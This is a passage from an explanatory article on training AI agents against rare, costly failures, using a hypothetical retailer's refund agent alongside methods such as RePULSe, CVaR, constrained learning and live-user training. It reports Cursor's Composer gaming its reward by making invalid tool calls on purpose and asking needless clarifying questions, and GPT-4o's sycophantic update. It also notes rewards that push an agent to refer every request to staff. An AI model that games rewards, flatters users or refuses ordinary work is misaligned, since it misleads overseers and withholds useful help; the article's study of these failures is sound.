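The refund agent is only partly grindable. The retailer can copy its own order database and business rules, but it has to simulate the bank, the courier and the customer. This is still far easier than Patel's hardest examples, such as winning a court case or building a business, where the result may take months or years and nobody can rerun the same events with one action changed.

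The customer is the hardest part to imitate, because the record contains only the customer's replies to what the agent did at the time. If the agent now asks for proof that the bank account belongs to the customer, which is the behaviour the retailer hopes to teach, the record contains no reply to that request. Another language model usually has to play the customer from that point on.

Any difference between the simulated customers and real ones can then affect what the agent learns. If the simulated customer always answers honestly, asking one question is enough to prevent the error, so training will reinforce asking and then paying, even though a real fraudster would lie. Training tends to produce this kind of mistake because it reinforces whatever scores well in the simulation, including behaviour that works only there. A high score in replay therefore shows that the agent does well in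 the simulation, but the retailer still needs to test the new version on real conversations, with staff approving its payments.

### Correcting for too many failures

A batch full of incidents also makes the work look more dangerous than it is. Suppose half the batch consists of replays that fail 30% of the time, and the reward counts losses in dollars. The expected loss is then $3,000 per conversation, compared with $2 on real traffic. A precaution that prevents every error but costs $50 per conversation in delay and staff time would seem worthwhile in training but lose money in use. This distortion does little harm if the agent can tell risky conversations from ordinary ones, because it can then take the precaution only where needed. If it can't, it may learn to send nearly everything to staff.

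Importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they occur and reweights them, is the standard correction. Let *d*(*x*) be how often a conversation occurs in deployment and *q*(*x*) how often the retailer draws it for training. For any quantity *f*, including a gradient,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x)\right]$$

as long as *q* can draw every conversation for which *f* matters. If risky conversations make up one in 3,000 of real traffic and half of the training batch, each gets a weight of 1/1,500. The reweighted batch has the same expected loss as real traffic but far less noise. With 8,192 rollouts, the relative error in the estimated loss falls from about 110% to 2.6%.

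This precision depends on knowing how common the risky conversations are. If one in 1,500 real conversations is risky and the retailer assumes one in 3,000, its estimate will be half the true loss, however many rollouts it runs.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier uses of this idea in reinforcement learning with rare events, by Frank and colleagues in 2008 and by Ciosek and Whiteson in 2017. Both chose what to sample to reduce the noise in estimates of the ordinary objective. This is harder with language models when the retailer wants to oversample particular outputs as well as particular conversations, because the weight of an output is a product of one ratio per token. If two models differ by just 1% on each token, so that every ratio is 1.01, the weight of a 1,000-token output is about 21,000, and a few outputs can dominate the estimate.

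### Training a second model to find bad outputs

RePULSe, which Zhao and colleagues tested on two-token completions, uses importance sampling differently, to search for the policy's worst outputs and directly reduce their probability. The developer supplies prompts and a separate reward model that scores any output. Training produces an improved policy and a second language model, called the proposal, that has learned to produce bad outputs.

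The method begins by defining the distribution from which it would like to sample. For a prompt *x* and an output *y* with reward *r*,

$$\pi_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

The exponential factor gives more weight to outputs with low rewards, and β sets how strongly. The policy's probability keeps the search on outputs that the policy might produce. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and β is 9.2, an error that the policy makes once in 10,000 attempts accounts for half of this target distribution.

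Nobody can sample from the target exactly, so RePULSe trains the proposal, *q*, to approximate it. The training penalizes *q* most for missing regions that the target covers, which encourages it to find many kinds of bad output instead of settling on one. At each step, the method draws several outputs from *q*, gives each a weight proportional to

$$w(y) \propto \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}}{q(y \mid x)}$$

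and scales the weights for each prompt to add up to 1. The weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the target, though with a finite sample the correction is slightly biased.

The policy update combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on the outputs found this way:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{bad}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

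Here *b* is the same baseline as in RLOO, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the chosen texts less likely, which is the reverse of supervised fine-tuning. Values of κ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values hurt average performance too much, and lower ones left too many bad outputs.

Zhao and colleagues first tried a more obvious penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad outputs with their average reward as the baseline. It worked badly because almost every output in such a sample is bad, so training rewards the least bad ones for beating the average. The policy soon learned to produce outputs that were poor but not the worst. A refund agent trained this way might learn to overpay by $5,000 instead of $20,000.

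RePULSe can avoid much of the slowdown that rare failures cause in ordinary training. If the proposal supplies failures at a steady rate, each update changes the failure rate *p* in proportion to *p* instead of *p*², so cutting it from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 takes no more updates than cutting it from one in 100 to one in 1,000. With a fixed β, this advantage fades once *p* falls well below *e* to the power −β, because the target then contains few failures. Targeting only outputs below a reward cut-off would avoid that, but it did worse in limited tests, perhaps because the proposal has nothing to learn from when no sampled output falls below the cut-off.

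In the two-token experiment, RePULSe further reduced swear words with almost no loss in average reward. But the reward came from a toxicity classifier, and the trained policy ended up completing "This man is a" with phrases such as "contributor contributor". The experiment shows that the search works in a setting where the policy could score well without writing sensible English. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model brought back varied answers, such as "college professor", but introduced a trade-off between average performance and bad outputs.

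The larger experiments used this penalty throughout. One trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with 135 million weights, to write up to 20 tokens, and the other trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with about a billion, to write up to 100. Both used 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke harmful answers. For the smaller model, rewards ranged from about −7 to 7, and an output counted as bad if its reward fell below −5. For the larger one, rewards ranged from about −10 to 10, and the threshold was −7.

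RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs in both experiments, though for the smaller model this held only among the settings that made bad outputs rarest. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the average return of the smaller model's worst 0.01% of outputs, a share they chose to match the cut-off for bad outputs. Bad outputs were therefore roughly as rare as the refund agent's errors. Each setting had ten training runs, and each run was tested on 50,000 outputs, so a setting's result may be based on about 50 bad outputs in total.

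Attacks that add an optimized ten-token string to a harmful prompt appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe, but the test used only ten prompts, so this is weak evidence.

Each update takes about twice as much computation, because RePULSe samples from the proposal as well as the policy. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the policy half as often, yet it still did better. This advantage probably depends on the policy having little left to learn from ordinary training. With a weaker drift penalty, which slows convergence, RePULSe after two passes over the data was far behind the standard methods after four. A run with the billion-weight model took a modest 16 or so hours of GPU time, but a refund conversation with tool calls is much longer than 100 tokens.

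The refund agent would be a hard case for RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues warn that the proposal may have little to learn from if the model rarely fails to begin with. RePULSe also searches for bad outputs to a given prompt, not for dangerous prompts, and the agent's errors may depend mostly on what the customer writes. Replay could help with both problems by supplying conversations in which errors are fairly common. The proposal could then search for other errors in those conversations.

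The reward model also has to recognize costly mistakes. On harmless prompts, the smaller model's proposal drifted towards nonsense, such as muddled instructions for using a plunger. A refund proposal could likewise produce rude or garbled replies that score badly but lose no money, and fail to produce a polite message that accompanies a payment to the wrong account. Checking the payment against the order record would be a better way to score replies than judging their general quality. The retailer would also have to guard the proposal closely, because it would be a model trained to make bad payments.

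### Counting only the worst outcomes

The retailer could instead keep the same samples and change the training objective to conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average outcome over a fixed share of cases with the worst results, such as the worst 1% of conversations. Training to improve that average ignores how well the other 99% went, so many good conversations can no longer offset a terrible one.

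*World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains a motion planner against a learned model of its surroundings, derives how much CVaR increases the weight of a rare bad outcome. If each scene has two possible outcomes and the worse one has probability *p*, the ordinary average gives that outcome a weight of *p*. CVaR, which averages over only the worst fraction τ of outcomes, gives it a weight of *p*/τ, as long as *p* is smaller than τ. An outcome with a 1% chance therefore gets a weight of 20% when training considers only the worst 5%.

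For a failure that costs *C* when it happens and nothing otherwise, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = C \min\left(1, \frac{p}{\tau}\right)$$

As this formula shows, CVaR does little for a simple pass/fail error. With τ at 1%, the refund agent's CVaR is $200, which is its expected loss of $2 multiplied by 100, so lowering it means reducing the same failures as before. If the retailer sets τ below the failure rate, at 0.001% for instance, CVaR stays at $20,000 whether the agent fails once in 10,000 conversations or once in 20,000, and small improvements earn no reward. CVaR changes the agent's priorities only when the failure has to be weighed against other outcomes, such as slow replies or $20 mistakes.

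It also wastes samples, because a simple implementation throws away every sample outside the tail. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a central challenge for CVaR methods. In a batch of 8,192 rollouts, the worst 0.1% is eight rollouts, which would contain 0.82 serious errors on average.

#### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that insurers and flood engineers use, offers a way to estimate the tail from less extreme data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, choose a threshold *u*, take the losses above it, and fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The curve has a scale ν and a shape ξ, which describes how quickly large losses become rare. If a share *P* of all losses exceeds the threshold, the estimate is

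$$\text{CVaR}_\tau \approx u + \frac{\nu}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{(P/\tau)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right]$$

for ξ below 1 and not equal to zero. Suppose 1% of losses exceed $500, ν is $1,000 and ξ is 0.4. The average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases then comes to about $8,500. Among 100,000 losses, a direct average would use only the worst 100, while the curve uses all 1,000 above the threshold.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested this on option hedging, in which a small neural network adjusts a position in an asset every day for 63 days to offset the payment that will be due on an option. They trained one network with ordinary CVaR and one with the extreme-value estimate, both on the worst 0.1% of outcomes. On 100,000 ordinary simulated price paths, the networks performed almost identically, each with a mean error of −1.31. On 3,000 paths chosen because the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%, the extreme-value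 network had a mean error of 10.03, compared with 17.49 for ordinary CVaR, and a largest error of 84, compared with 114. The advantage remained when they cut the training data from 400,000 paths to 50,000.

The result is encouraging, but the two networks reached similar CVaR on ordinary validation data by the end of training. The benefit appeared when the researchers selected extreme market movements, and they caution against assuming that overall risk fell by the same amount.

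The method would not transfer easily to the refund agent. Training calculates a gradient through the losses, so they must change smoothly with the network's weights. They do when the network sets the size of a hedge, but not when it chooses words or decides whether to call a payment tool. The retailer's losses may not follow one curve either. Most $20 mistakes could be arithmetic errors, while $20,000 errors come from paying the wrong account, in which case the small mistakes reveal little about the large ones. The approach looks more promising where one fault produces losses of every size. If the fit fails a statistical test, the method reverts to ordinary CVaR.

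#### One model with adjustable caution

The retailer may want more caution with a large trade refund than with a $15 return. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the risk level, meaning the share of worst outcomes to consider, as an input. A small extra network converts this number into a mixture of five sets of weight adjustments. During training, the method also learns a reward threshold for each prompt and risk level and penalizes outputs that fall below it, so it doesn't have to rank a batch and discard most of it.

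The experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights, trained at five risk levels from 10% to 90% and tested at levels in between. On a test of harmful answers, its average score over the worst 20% of outputs was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that level and 5.57 for one trained for the worst 90%. Putting the risk level into the prompt of an untrained model gave just 0.98. The adjustments added only about 1% to the number of weights and 8% to the training time.

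The evidence is for a tail of 10%, which is a thousand times larger than the refund agent's failure rate of one in 10,000. The method also takes the worst share of answers to each prompt and then averages across prompts, so a rare and dangerous type of conversation counts no more than any other. It could make the agent more careful when handling trade refunds, but the retailer would still have to decide which conversations need the stricter setting.

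### Setting limits instead of prices

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the operator state a limit instead of a price. The agent maximizes its reward *J* while keeping the average of some cost *K* within a budget *B*. The usual technique gives the cost a multiplier λ, named after the mathematician Lagrange, and trains on

$$J - \lambda\,(K - B)$$

After each batch, the algorithm raises the multiplier λ if the measured cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under. The penalty on cost therefore keeps growing until the agent is within budget.

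*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) compares this technique with CVaR. Five agents defend a simulated company network against an intruder for 500 steps. Their actions include restoring an infected machine, which takes it offline, and blocking traffic between zones. Silva calls an episode catastrophic if the average alert level exceeds 8, a threshold meant to represent a coordinated compromise of many machines. The plain learning methods are versions of MAPPO, which adapts PPO to several agents.

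| Method | Episodes | Separate runs | Mean return | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 140 | 3 | −6,792 | 0% |
| Random valid actions | 140 | 3 | −5,149 | 10.7% |
| Plain MAPPO | 200 | 1 | −3,937 | 1.5% |
| MAPPO with CVaR reweighting | 100 | 1 | −5,131 | 9.0% |
| MAPPO with a network graph | 600 | 3 | −3,979 | 3.5% |
| The same with constraints | 600 | 3 | −6,992 | 0% |

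CVaR reweighting had six times the catastrophic rate of plain MAPPO. It also did worse on the measure it was meant to improve, with an average return of −6,509 in its worst 10% of episodes, compared with −6,226 for MAPPO. The reweighting gave weight only to the worst tenth of episodes in each batch. In a batch of eight, the size Silva used for another method in the study, that would leave one episode to learn from.

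The result is weaker evidence against CVaR than it first appears, and it does not show that a well-trained CVaR policy is more dangerous. It comes from one run of 100 episodes, half as long as the plain baseline's, with nine catastrophic episodes against three. The CVaR agents' mean return was also almost the same as that of random actions. They seem to have learned very little, which fits Silva's explanation that training had not yet produced enough variety for the reweighting to work. The study does show that discarding most of a small sample can stop learning altogether.

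The constrained agents had no catastrophic episodes in 600, or in another 600 from two longer runs. Their budget allowed 50 restorations per episode. The graph-based agents without constraints averaged 355 and exceeded the budget in every episode, while the constrained agents averaged 15.5 and exceeded it in two of 600 episodes. Mean return fell from −3,979 without the constraints to −6,992 with them.

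But agents that did nothing to the network also avoided catastrophe, and had a slightly better return than the constrained agents. A refund agent could likewise avoid catastrophe by sending every request to staff. Any retailer that tries constraints should therefore compare the trained agent with one that does this, and count how many refunds the trained agent still handles correctly by itself.

A limit on the rare failure itself would be hard to enforce through training. Suppose the retailer allows one serious error per 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the current rate, and updates λ after every 8,192 rollouts. About 44% of batches would contain no error, so λ would fall slightly after them even though the agent's error rate was ten times the limit. After the other batches, λ would jump. It would move in the right direction on average, but would take many batches to settle.

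Silva's constraints avoid this problem because they apply to common actions, such as restoring machines, rather than to the catastrophes. The retailer could likewise constrain an event that often precedes the error. If 1% of conversations included a payment to an account that is not on the order, a batch would contain about 82 such payments, enough to adjust λ sensibly. But the limit would also discourage legitimate payments to new accounts, and it would not address errors that arise in other ways.

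An agent can also stay within budget on average but exceed it in some episodes. Another of Silva's methods, which combined constraints with CVaR and further safeguards, averaged 48.2 restorations against a limit of 50 but exceeded the limit in 13.8% of episodes. If a single breach is unacceptable, the operator also needs a hard block. The constrained agents had one, which stopped them from taking a costly action once the budget for that action had run out, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect came from training and how much from the block. The retailer could add a similar block to its harness without retraining, so constrained training is worth its cost only if it does better than the block alone.

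## Training on rewards from live use

Simulated customers differ from real ones, and an agent can learn to exploit the difference during training. An operator avoids this by training on the agent's conversations with real customers and using their reactions as the reward. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this on a large scale.

### From a reaction to a reward

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability *q*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

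$$0.75q - 0.25(1-q) = q - 0.25$$

A model that maximizes this reward shows a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The two numbers in the reward set this threshold, so the developers don't train a separate filter.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. A model can raise its acceptance rate just by making fewer suggestions, but on the same traffic, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model therefore seems to have dropped mainly unwelcome ones.

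Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Because the policy gradient needs samples from the current policy, Cursor has to deploy each new version to users before it can collect the next batch, and in 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a small reproduction of Cursor's approach, points out that each request produces only one suggestion and one reaction, which rules out GRPO because it compares several answers to the same request. The RLinf team instead used a version of PPO that omits the second model used to predict a baseline, and this omission makes the updates noisier. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but another language model supplied the scores because the team had too few real users. The experiment therefore shows that one answer per request can be enough, but it did not test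 how well real reactions work as a reward.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training cycle. Cursor records how users respond to the current version, and a data pipeline turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals. Cursor then uses these signals to adjust the model's weights. It runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if they show no significant regression.

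The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps training on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users.

| Measure | Change |
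|---|---:|
| Agent's edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These gains are useful for a product with so many users, although Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains also apply to an older model, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 came out the same month and Composer 2.5 followed.

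Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even with on-policy data, and that training needs large batches to make progress. This is plausible, since a programmer may delete good code after a change of plan or keep bad code without reading it. Cursor has enough traffic to average out this noise. The retailer's refund agent handles only about 700 conversations in a five-hour cycle, with an average of 0.07 serious errors among them, so about 93% of cycles would contain none. By contrast, a fault in one of every 10,000 Tab requests would occur 40,000 times a day, which could be often enough to learn from if users' reactions reveal it.

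### How Composer avoided its penalties

Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. One arose because Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided a negative reward.

Jackson and colleagues do not explain how training could encourage an action whose examples it never used, but the policy gradient suggests a mechanism. On a hard task, most genuine attempts score below average, so training makes them less likely. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. The retailer would create a similar loophole if it discarded conversations that ended in a timeout or a failed order lookup.

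The second loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate of edits.

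This matters even more when failures are costly. Suppose the retailer's reward counts only serious errors. Paying a refund earns −*pC* on average, or −$2, while referring the customer to staff earns 0, so referral earns more at any failure rate above zero. Even if the agent became a hundred times safer, paying would still earn −$0.02, and training would still teach it to stop paying refunds.

The reward therefore has to include the value of finished work. If the retailer saves *g* each time the agent correctly settles a refund without staff, paying is better than referring when

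$$(1-p)g - pC > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{g}{g+C}$$

With *g* at $5 and *C* at $20,000, the agent should pay if the risk is below about one in 4,000. An average conversation, with a risk of one in 10,000, is worth about $3 to the retailer if the agent handles it. A trade refund with a 1% risk would cost the retailer about $195 on average, so it should go to staff.

This reward is right on average but could still mislead training on small batches. In a five-hour cycle without an error, every payment earns $5 and every referral earns nothing, so the update makes paying more likely, including in risky conversations that happened to end well. About 93% of cycles would have this effect. A cycle with an error would make paying much less likely, based on a single conversation.

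### Reading the reaction from what happens next

Most agents don't get feedback as easy to use as a programmer keeping or deleting an edit. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts a signal from whatever follows an action, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. A judge model reads the action and what followed, then votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the reward.

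Some replies also indicate what the agent should have done, such as checking a file first. The judge condenses such a reply into a short hint. A copy of the model with the hint in its prompt then acts as a teacher, and training moves the original model's token probabilities towards the teacher's. This is a form of self-distillation. The method adds this loss to the score-based one because nearly every turn gets a score, while hints are rarer but can guide individual tokens.

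Wang and colleagues tested the method on OpenClaw, a personal agent, with language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Each simulated user had a simple preference, such as the student's for homework answers without bold text or numbered lists. Training on all three users together took an average of 10.3 sessions to satisfy them consistently, compared with 14.1 using scores alone and 29.7 using hints alone. Two memory systems, which store notes and leave the model's weights unchanged, took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separately trained model, the advantage over memory disappeared (15.0 sessions against 15.1).

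The preferences in this test applied in every session, and users objected as soon as the agent ignored them. But if an agent refunds $20,000 to the wrong person, the payment tool may report success and the customer may thank the agent. A judge that sees only these responses would probably give the payment +1, and training would reinforce this costly error.

Thumbs-up ratings have other biases. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers conversational models in production, users often leave a model's clarifying questions unrated and rate only the final answer. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the ratings encourage flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped optimizing such signals directly and used them only as extra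 scores for ranking sampled responses.

Thumbs-up ratings encourage agents to ask too few questions, whereas Composer's reward encouraged too many. A refund agent trained on these ratings might learn not to ask for proof that the customer owns the bank account, even when asking would prevent a loss.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploits are more likely to be caught when a model trains on real users, because people trying to get something done notice and complain. Each exploit then works like a bug report. They also argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. A ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows what can happen when the reward does not.

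OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users can favour agreeable answers. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

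OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

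A deeper weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users like flattery, training on their ratings teaches the model to flatter, and testing on their ratings makes that look like an improvement. Similarly, a retailer that trains and tests its agent on customer satisfaction could approve an update that makes the agent pay false claims too readily.

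OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. The quick discovery is encouraging, but sycophancy was visible in ordinary conversations. A fault that appears in one conversation out of 10,000 and pleases the user could go undetected for much longer.

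### Rewards that arrive late

Slingshot AI has studied delayed rewards, such as whether a user returns days later, on Ash, its mental health support chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour after each reply, including agreement, complaints and later returns. They then used its predictions to choose among candidate replies in simulated conversations.

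Predicted returns differed little between candidate replies. The selected reply had a median advantage of 0.010, compared with 0.140 under a score that combined many behaviours. Choosing replies on predicted returns alone also improved predicted retention less than half as much as choosing them on the combined score. A single reply has little visible effect on what someone does next week, so choosing between replies also required quicker signals.

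Quick signals can be misleading, however. When Zhu and colleagues selected replies for user agreement alone, agreement rose by 7.3 percentage points and signs of distress fell by 1.8, but users also wrote almost three fewer words per message. The researchers conclude that people were disclosing less rather than feeling better. They now screen new rewards with simulated users before trying them on real users. Where simulation and live experiments both showed a significant change in retention, the direction matched in 86% of comparisons.

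Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the retailer found a wrong payment when it reconciled its accounts 30 days after the conversation, a five-hour training cycle would already have produced 144 newer versions of the agent. Training would have counted the conversation as a success until then, and the corrected reward would apply to a policy the retailer no longer used.

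Importance weights can partly correct for the change of policy if the retailer recorded the probability of each action at the time. But large weights add noise, so systems usually cap them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a case in which a live metric worsened by 0.5% when YouTube loosened its cap. The retailer could instead wait 30 days before training on any conversation, but it would then lose the main benefit of a fast cycle.

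Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. Clearer feedback would help with code that a programmer eventually runs, but not with an overpayment to a customer who keeps quiet about it.

### Experimenting on real customers

In reinforcement learning, an agent has to try a variety of actions to discover which are good. A poor suggestion from Tab distracts a programmer for a moment, but a refund agent has to send money to an unverified account to learn from its own experience that doing so is dangerous. Taking extra risks for training would add to the retailer's losses.

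Each new version is also an experiment in live use. Updating the agent every five hours could cut the damage from a version with a 1% failure rate from $20 million to about $140,000, but only if the retailer noticed the errors immediately. A faulty update can also reach a huge number of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Operators can reduce the risk by limiting what live training controls. According to the survey of economic applications, production systems usually confine reinforcement learning to a narrow part of the decision and keep the existing controller around it, along with guardrails and fallbacks. For example, the retailer could let live training adjust how the agent explains a refusal, while fixed rules decide which payments need approval.

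It could also run a shadow test, in which a new version proposes actions while the old one continues to serve customers. A shadow test cannot send money to the wrong account, but it produces no customer reactions, so staff have to judge the proposals.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Learning theorists have studied whether an agent can avoid such experiments altogether. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action permanently leads to high reward and the other to low reward. An agent that can learn only by acting has no way to tell which is which before it acts.

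Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor. At each of *T* steps, the agent sees an input *x* and either chooses an action *y* or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ be the probability that an action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all *T* steps safely. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

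$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where π with superscript *m* is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers. This suits rare failures well, because the agent does not have to cause one to learn how to avoid it.

The theory assumes that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input as the mentor's own choice there:

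$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here *L* limits how quickly the risk can grow as the inputs become less alike. The paper calls this assumption local generalization and proves that it is not enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. This can happen because the mentor's policy may be so complex that the agent learns nothing about one group of inputs from answers about another.

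The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with inputs that do not concentrate too heavily in any small region.) The agent limits how many mistakes it makes by keeping a weight for each candidate policy and lowering the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it checks before acting whether the mentor has chosen the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and asks for help if not. It also asks at random from time to time to keep the weights accurate.

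For inputs with *n* dimensions in a fixed range, the main guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\!\left(T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{queries}] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\log T\right)$$

leaving out factors that do not depend on *T*. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Ordinary guarantees in online learning cover only the average loss per step, which can approach zero while the total keeps growing.

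The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where some actions cannot be undone. It improves the query bound to roughly *T* to the power (2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2), but this is still barely below *T* when *n* is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten input dimensions the bound drops to one query per 100 steps only after 10<sup>44</sup> steps. The bound is an upper limit, so a real agent might need far less help. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

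Detection would also be a problem for the refund agent. A skilled fraudster makes a false claim look like an ordinary one, and changing a few digits in an account number can turn a safe payment into a $20,000 loss. Local generalization could hold only if the agent's measure of similarity included whether the account matches the order.

The mentor's reliability also matters. If the retailer's staff also made one serious error in 10,000 cases, their chance of handling 100,000 cases without one would be about 0.005%, so matching them on the product measure would give almost no assurance that the agent avoids serious errors. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar bound for the sum of the payoffs, which fits the retailer better because the company survives individual errors.

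Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use pessimism to decide when an agent should defer to a mentor. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a very large negative reward as possible. After a long run of high rewards, trying anything new therefore risks a large loss for little gain, by its own estimate. When its predicted value falls below a threshold, it hands control to a mentor. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, so that mentors do the exploring. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own reward-seeking never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The proof uses an idealized form of reasoning that no computer can carry out exactly.

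The retailer can still use the basic rule by having its harness refer a payment to staff for review unless they have already approved a similar one. The rule should be kept separate from the reward so that training cannot teach the agent to ask for help too often, as it did with Composer, or too rarely, as thumbs-up ratings might. Each staff answer would also give the retailer a human-checked decision in an unfamiliar case, without its having to make a $20,000 error first.

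## Training on a few hundred confirmed failures

Customers' reactions may not reveal an agent's costliest mistakes, but an investigation can establish what went wrong and what the agent should have done. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes how the delivery company Meituan trains a customer-service agent on such investigations. The agent handles complaints about food orders in Hong Kong, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and four other Gulf countries, and can issue refunds and compensation.

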